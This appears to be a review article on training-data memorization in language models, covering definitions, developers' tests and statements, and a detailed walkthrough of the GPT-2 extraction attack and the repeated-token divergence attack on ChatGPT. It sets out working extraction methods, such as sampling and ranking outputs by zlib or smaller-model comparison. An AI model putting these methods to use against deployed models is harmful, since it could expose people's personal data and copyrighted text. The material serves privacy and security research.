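# Extracting memorized training data from production language models

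## What memorization is and how text is extracted from a model

A large language model is a computer program that generates text. A developer builds one by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the program predicts a very large collection of existing text as well as it can. Most of what the weights encode is general, such as spelling, grammar and common facts. But they encode some passages so exactly that a person who can send prompts to the model can get the original wording back, sometimes including a private individual's name and telephone number.

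Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues first demonstrated extraction on a large model with ordinary training in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020). They recovered about 600 passages from GPT-2, which OpenAI had made public. Later attacks extracted text from commercial chatbots. Extraction matters for privacy because web text is full of personal details, and for copyright because much of that text has owners. It also affects how far anyone can rely on a developer's assurances, since usually only the developer of a commercial model knows what text it was trained on.

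### From next-token prediction to a chatbot

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. OpenAI estimates that one token is roughly three-quarters of an English word, so 50 tokens are about 38 words, but the ratio varies with the material. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports that 50 tokens averaged only 25 words in the Pile, a public collection of books, web pages and source code.

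In training, the model predicts each token of a document from the tokens before it, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The trained model can then assign a probability to every possible next token after any opening text. For example, if the training text included fairy tales, "time" will probably be the most likely token after "once upon a" (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024, *The Files are in the Computer*). Memorizing the training text completely would satisfy this objective best, because nothing predicts a document better than a copy of it. In practice, the training text is so large that models predict unseen documents almost as well, on average, as the ones they trained on. A small number of memorized passages barely changes that average, so models can memorize some passages even though many people took the similar averages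 as a sign that they memorize very little.

The model produces only probabilities for the next token. A separate procedure picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt yields the same output. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so one prompt can lead to many continuations. A common variant, top-*k* sampling, draws only from the *k* most probable tokens, where *k* is often 40. Many commercial products use some form of sampling.

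A model that has had only this training is called a base model, and it only continues text. *SoK* (Hartmann, Suri et al., 2023), a survey of research on memorization, describes the two further stages that usually follow. Developers first train the model on example prompts paired with good responses. Then people rate the model's answers, and developers use the ratings to train a second model to score answers. Those scores guide further training of the first model. The result is an aligned model, which follows instructions, replies like a chatbot and refuses some requests.

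A production model is the aligned model that the public uses inside a product, with an interface and often with filters that inspect prompts and outputs. An output filter can block a copied passage that the weights still encode, and so can a trained refusal if nobody finds a way around it. A product's behaviour is therefore a poor guide to what its weights contain.

### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

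Memorization means that a model's weights encode a specific piece of training text well enough for someone to recover it from the model. Extraction means prompting a model to output memorized text, word for word or nearly so. Regurgitation is any output of memorized text, whether or not the user wanted it. Cooper and Grimmelmann stress that memorization happens during training and that regurgitation is a later symptom of it. Regurgitation can happen without an attack. When OpenAI published 1,000 text samples from GPT-3, Carlini and colleagues found at least one memorized training passage among them.

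This usage is narrower than the everyday one. For example, GPT-2 completes "My address is 1 Main Street, San Francisco CA" with 94107, a correct postal code for the city. The model has in some sense memorized this, but extraction researchers mostly set such general knowledge aside and look for specific strings of text.

Much of the literature relies on two formal definitions, which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) state compactly in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. Here, *p* is a prompt, Gen(*p*) is the text the model generates from it, and *x* is a passage in the training data.

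- The passage *x* is *discoverably memorized* if the training data contain *p* followed directly by *x*, and Gen(*p*) = *x*. Suppose the data contain "My phone number is 555-6789". A researcher who has the data enters "My phone number is", and the model outputs "555-6789".
- The passage *x* is *extractably memorized* if someone without access to the training data can construct any prompt *p* for which Gen(*p*) = *x*. An outsider might feed a model short scraps of web text and find a stranger's contact details in the output.

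Discoverable and extractable memorization share the same equation but differ in who supplies the prompt. Testing for discoverable memorization requires the training data, so for most commercial models only the developer can do it properly. Extractable memorization is closer to what an attacker could achieve, but the attacker must show that the output was training text. The definition must also exclude prompts that already contain the text. Any chatbot will output a sentence if the prompt is "Repeat the following sentence" with the sentence attached, so Carlini and colleagues kept their prompts short to rule out such cases.

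*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test for memorized text, which appears in both research and developers' release reports. The tester takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it generates the other 50 exactly.

### Why 50 tokens

A short match between a model's output and its training data is weak evidence of memorization, because much of language is predictable. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) measures this on Wikipedia text with OLMo 2 32B, an open model. Given the opening of a passage, the model produced the correct next 10 tokens about 24% as often for passages outside its training data as for passages in it, so a good share of apparent memorization at that length is ordinary prediction.

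Nasr and colleagues looked for a length at which they could rule out coincidental matches. They took news articles written after RedPajama, a large public training set, was assembled, and measured how much wording the articles shared with existing text. Excluding direct quotations, no overlap was longer than 25 tokens. They doubled that length to be safe, so their test counts an extraction as successful when at least 50 consecutive tokens of output appear verbatim in the training data, or in a stand-in for it when the real data are secret.

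Tests were already using a length of 50 tokens, and Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim cases?*, call this the minimum the field tends to accept. Some studies have accepted 32.

Even a long match can be a false positive. GPT-2 was not trained on the Pile, but when Carlini, Lee and colleagues prompted it with passages from that dataset, it completed about 6% of the 50-token endings correctly, compared with 40% for a model of similar size that was trained on it. The sample deliberately over-represented text that occurs many times, and GPT-2's correct completions were largely number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases. Nasr and colleagues therefore also required a match to be varied enough to exclude such text.

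The test can also miss memorized text. A telephone number or a password is far shorter than 50 tokens, so it counts only when it is part of a longer copied run. A single altered character can also break a match. Cooper and colleagues describe a model that reproduced a famous sentence from *The Great Gatsby* but ended it with an ellipsis instead of a full stop, which the strict test counts as a failure.

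### How often one asks, and in what way

The probability that a model generates a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. This product can shrink quickly as the passage gets longer. For example, if every token in a 50-token passage has probability 0.99, sampling produces the whole passage about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). If every token has probability 0.9, sampling produces it only about once in 200 tries (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005).

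Repeated tries raise the chance of success. If one try succeeds with probability *q*, then *n* independent tries all fail with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For example, one coin flip gives heads half the time, but ten flips give at least one head 99.9% of the time.

| Probability of each token | Probability of the 50-token passage | Average tries per success | Tries for a 95% chance of success |
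|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 60.5% | 1.7 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 13 | 38 |
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 194 | 580 |
| 0.50 | about 1 in 10¹⁵ | about 10¹⁵ | about 3 × 10¹⁵ |

A tester learns very little from one failed attempt to extract a passage in the third row, because an attacker who prompts 580 times will probably get it. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* that such an attacker may also be able to recognise success, because there are other ways to check whether a card number or telephone number is real.

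The passage in the last row is very predictable by ordinary standards, since each token has even odds, yet producing it would still take about a quadrillion attempts. Asking many times is therefore not enough, in practice, to make a model write an arbitrary passage. For this reason, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, treat a probability of only one in a thousand as evidence of memorization. They also found passages that top-*k* sampling can never produce, because some necessary token falls outside the permitted set.

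Extraction depends on the decoding method as well as the number of attempts. In the earlier passage, each correct token has a probability of 0.9, so it is always the top choice and greedy decoding outputs the whole passage on the first try. But sampling can succeed where greedy decoding fails. Hayes and colleagues give a case from Pythia 12B, an open model, in which greedy decoding followed a training passage for 36 tokens. The correct next token ranked second, so greedy decoding chose the wrong one and never returned to the original. Sampling produced all 50 tokens 16.2% of the time, or about once in six tries. A single greedy query can therefore miss text that a model has memorized, even when the prompt is the passage's true opening.

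Longer prompts also extract more memorized text. In a sample weighted towards repeated text, Carlini, Lee and colleagues got a model with 6 billion parameters to complete 33% of passages from 50 tokens of context and 65% from 450. Prompting an aligned model with the start of a passage may not work at all, because a chatbot tends to reply to a text instead of continuing it.

A report that a model did not output a text is therefore incomplete unless it also gives the prompt, the decoding method, the number of tries and the standard for a match. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) notes that successful extraction is evidence of memorization, but failed extraction does not necessarily rule it out.

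### Perplexity and membership inference

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a given text. For a text of *n* tokens, the formula is

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log Pr(*xᵢ* | *x₁*, …, *xᵢ₋₁*)),

which is one divided by the typical (geometric mean) probability of a token. A perplexity of 1 means perfect prediction, and a perplexity of 2 means that the model does about as well as someone calling a fair coin at every token. The passages in the first and third rows of the table have perplexities of about 1.01 and 1.11. That looks like a trivial gap, but over 50 tokens it separates a passage that usually appears from one that appears once in 200 tries.

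Membership inference means estimating from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. The simplest method is to compute the text's perplexity and guess that the model was trained on it if the perplexity is unusually low. But some text is easy for any model to predict. "I love you" repeated twenty times has a low perplexity whatever the training data were. Better methods, including those in the GPT-2 attack, therefore check whether the perplexity is low compared with another measure of how predictable the text is.

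Even a correct membership inference shows only that the model retains some trace of the text, without showing what, while extraction produces the text itself. Cooper and colleagues note that reliable membership inference is extraordinarily difficult for large language models and that extraction is relatively straightforward. They also warn against inferring too much from failed extraction, since Meta's Llama models yielded no distinctive text from many books they had certainly been trained on.

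### Four kinds of evidence

Four bodies of evidence bear on how much training text a commercial model will release. One is developers' own statements and tests. Developers hold the training data, so they can measure how often a model completes its training text under a procedure they choose, but outsiders can rarely repeat these tests. Another is measurements on open models, which show how much models memorize and under what conditions. Anyone with the computing power can repeat these measurements, but they apply to a closed product only by analogy.

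Attacks on commercial models test whether an outsider can get training text past a product's safeguards. A successful attack sets a minimum on what the model has memorized, and the arithmetic above applies to an unsuccessful one. Counts from user conversations, which have come to light through lawsuits, measure how often copied text reaches people using the product for their own purposes. These counts depend on what users ask for as well as what the weights contain, so they can be low even when a determined attacker could recover a great deal of text from the model.

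## What developers said about memorization and how they tested for it

Developers have discussed memorization mainly in copyright disputes, where they mostly make legal arguments and promises, and in the technical reports they publish with new models, which contain most of their measurements. They made some of these statements before Nasr and colleagues published their attack on ChatGPT on November 28, 2023, and others after.

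### Statements before the ChatGPT attack

In October 2019 the US Patent and Trademark Office asked for comments on AI and intellectual property. OpenAI argued in an undated reply, *Comment Regarding Request for Comments on Intellectual Property Protection*, that training a model on copyrighted works is fair use, meaning copying that US law allows without the owner's permission. It argued in part that training does not give the public a substitute for the works. OpenAI wrote that well-constructed systems "generally do not regenerate, in any nontrivial portion, unaltered data" from a particular work, and that nobody could read a given web page by studying a system trained on it or that system's outputs.

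OpenAI supported this legal argument with reasoning about overfitting instead of a measurement. An overfit model does well on its training data and badly on anything new. OpenAI compared one to a program that can repeat sentences it has heard but cannot produce new ones. A model can write good new text and also have memorized a lot, which this reasoning ruled out. OpenAI's own example of a modern system was GPT-2, from which Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues later extracted training text. OpenAI called infringing output an "unlikely accidental outcome" and proposed that courts handle such cases as they would handle copying by a person.

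GitHub, which hosts software projects, counted how often its product Copilot recited training code. Copilot suggests code while a programmer types, and nearly 300 employees had used an early version in their daily work. In *GitHub Copilot research recitation*, GitHub (2021) compared all 453,780 Python suggestions they received with the training code. The software flagged any overlap of at least 60 "words" (about six lines of code), counting every bracket and punctuation mark as a word. It found 473 such suggestions, or 185 after near-repeats were removed. An engineer reviewed those by hand and set aside 144 as repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers, or routine code that most programmers would write the same way. That left 41 recitations, or about one for every ten weeks that one person used Copilot for Python.

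The 473 flagged suggestions are 0.1% of the total, which is the figure in TechnoLlama's *Is GitHub's Copilot potentially infringing copyright?*. The 41 recitations are 0.009%. In *Introducing code referencing for GitHub Copilot*, GitHub (2023) put matches at "less than one percent" of suggestions. Even low rates can add up to many recitations because programmers see many suggestions. At one recitation per ten weeks of use, a product with a million weekly users would produce about 100,000 recitations a week. GitHub cautioned that its own developers might not be typical users.

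The 60-word minimum also prevented the test from finding short strings, such as a password or an email address. GitHub said verbatim personal data was "rare" in its internal testing, but gave no count, and described a filter for email addresses. These statements come from a list of frequently asked questions quoted in *Not trained on MS closed source* (excors, 2022) on the news site LWN.

OpenAI published a safety document for GPT-4 in March 2023, as an appendix to *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The company listed privacy among the risks it had studied and described its countermeasures, including training the model to refuse requests for personal information, but gave no memorization rate. It warned that its safeguards in general "remain brittle in some cases". Nasr and colleagues attacked a different model, gpt-3.5-turbo. No publication describes how OpenAI tested that model for memorization,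 so the attack did not contradict any published result for it.

Developers made their last statements before the attack in response to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Artificial Intelligence Study*, for which initial comments were due by October 30, 2023. The Office later quoted several of them in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*. Google wrote that there is "no copy of the training data" in a model. OpenAI called the opposing view "a common and unfortunate misperception of the technology" and described weights as "large strings of numbers". That description is accurate, but it would fit any digital file, including a scanned novel, so it does not settle whether the weights encode a particular passage. The Office concluded that training does not appear to restrict a model to abstract patterns.

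Meta cited a memorization rate of about 1%, from research by Carlini and colleagues on GPT-J, which is not a Meta model. The U.S. Copyright Office replied that even 1% may not be trivial, given that GPT-J's training set contained more than 200 million documents.

### Statements after the attack

Replies in the same study were due on December 6, 2023, eight days after the attack became public. In its reply, as quoted by the U.S. Copyright Office, OpenAI acknowledged that a model may "on rare occasions" output a verbatim excerpt of its training data "when prompted with a different portion of that data". It called this "a bug, not a feature" and added that developers take steps against it. The acknowledgement describes only a user who already has part of a document and gets more of it, so it doesn't cover the ChatGPT attack, in which the prompts contained none of the text that came out.

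On December 27, 2023, *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over the use of its articles. OpenAI (2024) responded on January 8 in a post titled *OpenAI and journalism*, where it called regurgitation "a rare bug that we are working to drive to zero". The post gives no rate or test for either the claim that regurgitation is rare or the promise to eliminate it. OpenAI conceded that memorization is more common when content appears more than once in the training data.

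OpenAI also objected to how the *Times* had obtained its examples. It suspected the newspaper of prompting the model with "lengthy excerpts of articles", and of either instructing it to regurgitate or picking the best results from many attempts. The objection is reasonable when estimating how often ordinary readers get copied articles from ChatGPT, but much weaker when determining what the weights contain. Developers themselves measure memorization by giving a model part of a document and checking whether it produces the rest.

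OpenAI later told the Copyright Office that it avoids collecting training text from websites that "primarily aggregate personally identifiable information" (*Summary of Ex Parte Meeting Regarding Copyright Office Artificial Intelligence Study*, 2024). This should keep out people-search sites, but it does not cover the names and telephone numbers on ordinary web pages, such as a contact line at the foot of a company's announcement.

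### The in-house prefix test

Developers' technical reports contain measurements of memorization, most of them from some version of the prefix test, in which a model gets 50 tokens of training text and has to produce the next 50. Google describes its version in *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), which covers a family of models with downloadable weights. Google drew a large sample of passages from the training data, spread evenly across its sources. A passage counted as exactly memorized if all 50 tokens of the output matched the original. It counted as approximately memorized if the output was within an edit distance of 10%, meaning that changing, adding or deleting up to about five tokens would make it match. The memorization rate is the share of all outputs that matched.

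Google traces such tests to its 2022 report on PaLM, an earlier language model. It published further results for its open models in *Gemma* (2024) and *Gemma 2* (2024), and for its commercial models in *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Meta tested its largest open model of the time, with 405 billion parameters, for *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

| Report | Date | Reported memorization |
|---|---|---|
| *Gemma* | March 2024 | Much lower than PaLM's or comparable to it, depending on the text sampled |
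| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | July 2024 | 1.13% for sequences of 50 tokens, 3.91% for sequences of 1,000 |
| *Gemma 2* | August 2024 | Below 0.1% |
| *Gemma 3 Technical Report* | March 2025 | Much lower than earlier Google models; approximate matches about 24 times as common as exact ones |
| *Gemini 2.5* | July 2025 | Significantly lower than all earlier Google models tested |

Google's figures indicate a real decline in memorization across its own models. They aren't directly comparable with Meta's, so they don't show that Gemma 2 memorized a tenth as much as Llama 3. Meta sampled passages according to how often they occur in the training data, then weighted the results by how common each kind of passage is. It also counted a success whenever the output included the true continuation. Google sampled differently, which can change the results considerably. In the first row of the table,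 Gemma looked either much better than PaLM or about the same, depending on which text was used.

The measured rate also depends on the matching rule. For Gemma 3, the exact rate leaves out more than nine in ten of the passages that the model reproduced nearly word for word. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which presents a collection of Portuguese web text, used an even stricter rule. It gave models the first half of each of 1,000 documents from the collection and counted how many words they got right before their first mistake. The count was six or fewer in over 99% of cases, and the paper concluded that memorization was minimal. But a model that changed the second word of a page and copied the rest would score one under this rule. The paper also reported low overall word overlap, which makes its conclusion more credible.

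The prefix test also compares each output only with the passage that the prompt came from, so it can miss text memorized from another training document that opens in a similar way. When Carlini and colleagues searched the whole training set for each output, they found more memorized text than when they checked only the true continuation.

An average memorization rate can also obscure large differences between works. Cooper and colleagues found that memorization varies widely from book to book, and that the seven largest models they tested, including Meta's large Llama models, had memorized some books extensively. A model with a 1% rate across its training set could have memorized most of a few works and almost nothing of most others, so an author whose book is one of the few learns little from the average about how much of it was memorized.

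In *Gemma*, Google called discoverable memorization "a reasonable upper-bound" on what an attacker could extract. The reasoning is that an attacker without the training data must guess prompts, while the tester has the opening of every passage. That bound is plausible for a base model if the tester tries hard enough. But single attempts miss some memorized text, and chatbots often do not continue a passage, so the rate from a particular prefix test is not an upper bound on what anyone could extract from the finished product.

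### Tests for personal data and divergence

Google also checked its models' memorized outputs for personal data, using a commercial tool that flags possible personal details, such as names, telephone numbers and account numbers, and sorts them by severity. The first Gemma models had memorized some text that the tool classed as personal. For Gemma 2, Google reported no high-severity data, and lower-severity personal information in 0.00026% of memorized data. Google found no personal data in the memorized outputs of Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5. The tool ignores context and produces many false positives, so Google argued that its counts were probably too high.

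That argument holds only for the outputs that the tool examined. If a model recited someone's telephone number correctly in the middle of otherwise altered text, the test would not count the output as memorized, and the tool would never examine it. When memorization is rare, there are also few outputs to examine. If a developer tests 100,000 passages and the model has memorized 0.1% of them, the tool examines 100 outputs. Finding no personal data in those 100 is statistically compatible with a true share of up to about 3%. Google was suitably careful when it described the rate for Gemma 3 as low, "below our detection thresholds".

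The Gemma 2 figure of 0.00026%, or about one in 385,000, is also hard to interpret. If the model memorized fewer than one passage in a thousand, Google would have had to test more than 380 million passages to expect a single case. Either the test was extremely large or the percentage is not a share of memorized passages.

For *Gemini 2.5*, Google went beyond the prefix test and tried a divergence attack, the kind that Nasr and colleagues had used on ChatGPT. This attack fills a model's context with repeated tokens, which sometimes makes the model stop repeating them and produce unrelated text. Google sent 3,750 prompts, 30 for each of 125 characters. The Gemini 2.5 models diverged about 59% of the time, and two smaller models from the previous generation about 69%. When a model did not diverge, it often refused or misunderstood the request. Roughly 0.2% of the text the models produced after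 diverging matched training data, and much of that was boilerplate code or web content.

This is useful evidence because it tests how the model behaves under attack and checks the output against the real training data, but the test is small compared with what an attacker could run. If the 0.2% is a share of outputs, Google found four or five memorized outputs among about 2,200 that diverged. At the same rates, someone who sent 100,000 prompts could expect nearly 120 memorized outputs. The result applies only to the models Google tested, since a successor has different weights and may have different training data.

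In a footnote to its Gemma 3 measurements, Google disclaims any implication that a model "contains" its training data in the sense of holding a copy, and describes the model as "statistically able to generate such training data" in certain cases. Google had already taken this position before the Copyright Office. Whatever its legal merits, the disclaimer does not change the measurement, which tests whether the model outputs the text.

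### What only a developer can test

A developer can estimate what share of the training data a model has memorized by testing it on passages drawn at random from that data. Outsiders can download Gemma or Llama 3 and prompt them as often as they like, but without the training data they have to guess which texts to try. They also have to check outputs against public text, so if an output came from a private or licensed source, they may find no match and wrongly treat it as new writing.

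A developer can also count how often each passage occurs in the training data. Meta built an index of every sequence of tokens in its training data for this purpose. These counts give mixed support to the common reassurance that models mostly repeat text found all over the internet. GitHub's results seem to support it, since all 41 recitations came from code that appeared in at least ten files, and 35 came from code in more than a hundred. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), by contrast, reports that Comma, an open model with public training data, often repeated rare text. Prefix prompts led Comma to produce 1,008 outputs with a match of at least 50 tokens. In 70% of them, the first 50 tokens of the longest match occurred fewer than ten times in the training data, and in 22% they occurred only once.

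The tests used different prompts as well as different models and data. GitHub's programmers were writing their own code, and Copilot recited mostly when a file was nearly empty and gave it little context. The Comma test supplied the openings of training documents, most of which are not famous. The reassurance may therefore be accurate about what ordinary users see but not about what the weights contain.

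A developer with access to the base model can also run the same test before and after alignment, and with the product's filters on and off, to see whether a low score reflects less memorization or only better concealment. *Fine PT-PT Web* similarly compares a model trained on its text with the model it started from, and reports similar scores. When a company offers only a finished chatbot, outsiders can't make this comparison.

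Even with this access, a developer still has to work out which prompts to try. Google could have run a divergence test on its models at any time, but it took the method it used from Nasr and colleagues' attack on ChatGPT.

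## Extraction from GPT-2, checked by hand

Before the attack on GPT-2, researchers had extracted secrets from much smaller models, often after planting the secrets themselves. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added one sentence containing a social security number to a collection of financial news articles and trained a model on the result. When they entered the sentence up to the first few digits of the number, the model completed it. They had stopped training before the model began to overfit, and the model was too small to store all its training text.

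Planted secrets, which the researchers called canaries, also let them detect memorization too weak for the model to output the secret. Suppose the planted sentence is "The random number is 281265017". The researchers computed the model's probability for that sentence and for the same sentence with every other nine-digit number, then ranked all billion versions. They defined exposure as

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted secret).

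If the planted number ranks first, its exposure is about 30, the maximum here. If it ranks 1,000th, its exposure is about 20, and someone who guesses numbers in the order the model ranks them finds it in 1,000 tries instead of several hundred million. In this experiment, one planted copy was enough to rank first, though training repeated that copy on every pass through the data.

The researchers also tried to extract secrets they had not planted. They trained models on the emails of employees at Enron, a bankrupt energy company, and extracted three of the ten credit card and social security numbers they tested. They then planted a phrase 10,000 times in the training data of Smart Compose, a Google product that suggests how to finish a sentence in an email. The phrase reached an exposure of only 10, too low for their extraction method. Exposure is still in use. *Unmasking the Secret Code*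 (2026) applies it to fine-tuned language models, and *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) applies it to models that predict people's movements.

These extractions all relied on knowing the secret's format in advance. They did not show whether someone who did not know what to look for could extract ordinary training text from a large model.

### The choice of GPT-2

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues tried this on GPT-2. OpenAI at first withheld the full model for fear of misuse, as it explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It then released GPT-2 in stages, ending with the 1.5-billion-parameter version. GPT-2's training set contained slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text, according to *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019). OpenAI collected the documents by following links that Reddit users had posted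 and others had voted up.

Since the model was public and its training text came from public web pages, extracting that text would do little harm. But OpenAI had not published the training set, so the researchers could not tailor their attack to it, even by accident. They used the model only to generate text and compute probabilities, without examining its weights. They counted any training text the model produced, rather than targeting a particular person or document.

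### Generating 600,000 samples

The attack generated a lot of text with GPT-2, then picked out the samples most likely to be memorized. In their first attempt, the researchers prompted the model with only the marker that opens a document and generated 256 tokens, using top-*k* sampling with *k* = 40. They did this 200,000 times and sorted the samples by perplexity.

This method turned up the full text of the MIT License (a common software licence) and the user guidelines of the streaming site Vaughn Live. GPT-2 produced the guidelines several hundred times. All the memorized text the researchers found this way had probably occurred many times in the training data. In most of the false positives, GPT-2 repeated one phrase over and over.

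To get more varied text, the researchers added two other methods. One varied the temperature, which controls how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. A high temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, which leads to unusual openings, but if it stayed high, the model would soon diverge from any memorized passage it had started. The researchers therefore lowered the temperature from 10 to 1, the normal setting, over the first 20 tokens.

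The remaining method prompted GPT-2 with 5 to 10 tokens from web pages the researchers had collected themselves. They did not use Reddit links to find these pages, to limit the overlap with GPT-2's training data. Each of the three methods produced 200,000 samples.

### Ranking the samples

The researchers ranked each set of samples in six ways. The simplest used perplexity alone. A variant used the lowest perplexity of any 50-token window, which can find a memorized passage surrounded by new text.

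The other four compared GPT-2's perplexity with a second measure. Two used smaller versions of GPT-2, called Small and Medium, which had the same training data but less capacity to memorize it. A passage that only the largest version predicts well is therefore a good candidate for memorized text. Another compared a sample's perplexity before and after converting it to lower case. The conversion changes the perplexity of "I love you" only a little, but it changes that of a memorized headline a lot.

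The last comparison used zlib, a file compression program. It greatly shrinks repetitive text but uses no information about what is on the web. If zlib cannot compress a sample much and GPT-2 still predicts it almost perfectly, the sample may well have been in GPT-2's training data. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for three samples. The score is the compressed size divided by the natural logarithm of the perplexity, so a high score suggests memorization.

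| Invented sample | Perplexity | Log of perplexity | Compressed size | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I love you", repeated | 1.1 | 0.095 | 240 bits | about 2,500 |
| A memorized software notice | 1.3 | 0.262 | 4,800 bits | about 18,300 |
| A newly written story | 10 | 2.303 | 4,800 bits | about 2,100 |

Perplexity alone would put the repeated phrase first. The zlib score puts the memorized notice far ahead of both others.

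### Checking 1,800 candidates

The researchers combined three ways of generating text with six ways of ranking it, which gave 18 combinations. For each combination, they chose 100 of the 1,000 highest-ranked samples as candidates, favouring the top of the list so that about half came from the first 250. They also removed near-duplicates.

One of four researchers then searched the web for each candidate. A candidate passed if a substantial part of it exactly matched text on a page that Google found. OpenAI staff then searched the training set for the candidates, and confirmed a candidate if all its three-word sequences occurred close together there. That rule can accept some text that only resembles the original, but the web search had already required identical wording.

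About a third of the candidates, 604 different passages, were memorized. The table shows how many of the 100 candidates for each combination were memorized. Some passages appeared under several rankings, so the bottom row is smaller than the sum of the rows above it.

| Ranking method | Start marker only | Falling temperature | Web snippets | Total out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 9 | 3 | 39 | 51 |
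| Lowest perplexity in a window | 33 | 28 | 58 | 119 |
| Comparison with GPT-2 Small | 41 | 42 | 58 | 141 |
| Comparison with GPT-2 Medium | 38 | 33 | 45 | 116 |
| Comparison with zlib | 59 | 46 | 67 | 172 |
| Comparison with lower case | 53 | 22 | 60 | 135 |
| Different passages | 191 | 140 | 273 | 604 |

Comparison with zlib found more than three times as much memorized text as plain perplexity. But much of it was common text, such as headlines and licences, and only one find was a random-looking string. The comparisons with the Small and Medium models found 13 and 10 such strings. An attacker looking for passwords or account numbers would therefore do better with one of these two comparisons, even though their overall success rates are lower.

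The advantage of zlib may also be specific to this kind of attack. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) gave GPT-Neo 1.3B, another open model, the true openings of training passages and ranked 20 possible continuations of each. Most ranking methods did about as well as plain likelihood, which is equivalent to perplexity here, and the lower-case comparison did worse. This is probably because a true opening steers the model towards the right passage, so there are fewer repetitive loops to filter out.

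### What the passages contained

Of the 604 passages, 109 were US and international news, the largest group. Another 79 were log files and error reports, 54 were legal notices, and 54 were lists of named items, such as countries or games. There were also 53 forum or wiki entries, 50 working web addresses, 31 pieces of computer code and 25 religious texts. Some passages contained people's names or contact details.

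Many of the headlines came from lists on The Hill, an American news site. Each list began with two words run together, as in "TrumpJesuit", and ended with "MORE". The researchers found "TrumpJesuit" nowhere else on the web and suggested that such oddities had helped GPT-2 memorize the lists. This is plausible, since a token sequence that always has the same continuation is easy to predict.

The 256-token limit cut some passages short. When the researchers fed one piece of code back in and let the model continue, they recovered a whole file of 1,450 lines nearly word for word. GPT-2 also joined unrelated memorized fragments into one text. In one sample, it wrote about a real murder and named a victim of a different crime as the killer. A memorized passage in an output is therefore not evidence that the rest of the output is true.

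### *k*-eidetic memorization

Memorizing the MIT License is unremarkable because the license occurs thousands of times on the web. To separate such cases from more worrying ones, the researchers defined a string as *k*-eidetic memorized if someone can extract it from the model and it occurs in at most *k* training documents. This *k* is unrelated to the one in top-*k* sampling. The smaller the *k*, the more likely the memorization is to be unintended and harmful. For example, an extractable name and telephone number that appear only on one person's web page would have *k* = 1.

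The clearest example is a UUID, a long identifier that software generates so that no two should be the same. GPT-2 produced one that a Google search found in three web documents, only one of which was in the training set. Such a match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so random strings are better evidence of memorization than ordinary sentences.

However, a string found in only one document can occur many times in it. The researchers list nine other random strings that GPT-2 memorized, each from a single document where it occurred between 10 and 311 times. GPT-2 also went through its training data about 12 times, so it would have processed even the least repeated string about 120 times.

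Another test shows how much repetition GPT-2 needed to memorize a string. One training document contained a long list of Reddit links, some repeated many times. The researchers prompted the model with the part that all the links shared and sampled 10,000 continuations. The largest version of GPT-2 produced all ten of the reported links that occurred at least 33 times and none of the three that occurred 17 times or fewer. The Medium version produced four of those ten and the Small version none, which was early evidence that larger models memorize more.

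Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, attributed the success of the GPT-2 attack largely to repeated text. Models of up to about GPT-2's size generated sequences that occurred ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as sequences that occurred once. The ranking methods they tested were also close to chance, on average, at recognising sequences that occurred only once. But with a threshold that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 sequences that weren't in the training data, the comparison with a smaller model still identified 10% of the sequences that occurred once, against up to 60% of heavily repeated ones.

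The attack is therefore good evidence that text repeated on a single web page is at risk, but much weaker evidence about a sentence that someone posted once. Attackers who already have the opening of a document may be able to extract rarer text, as the prefix test on Comma did.

### Text that had left the web

GPT-2 reproduced some text that was no longer on the pages it had come from. The researchers could identify this text only because Google still had cached copies. Some of it was trivial, such as error logs from a web server whose owner had since fixed the fault. But a model can also reproduce text from a page that someone took down for good reason. Deleting the page does not change the weights of a model that has already memorized it, and the model may become the easiest place to find the text.

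The web search probably missed the most extreme cases of this. If a page had also disappeared from Google's cache, the researchers would have had nothing to match the sample against and would not have counted it. They report that they never found the source of one long encoded string, which looks like part of an image listing. They also left out several working web addresses that they could not trace to any page.

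### What the attack could and could not establish

Nasr and colleagues estimate that the attack verifiably recovered about 0.00001% of GPT-2's training data. Carlini, Lee and colleagues give 0.00000015% for the same attack, and neither paper shows its calculation. Both figures look too low as shares of the text itself, because 0.00001% of 40 gigabytes is 4 kilobytes, or fewer than seven characters for each of the 604 samples. If GPT-2 had memorized all the samples in full, they would total roughly 600 kilobytes, or 0.0015%.

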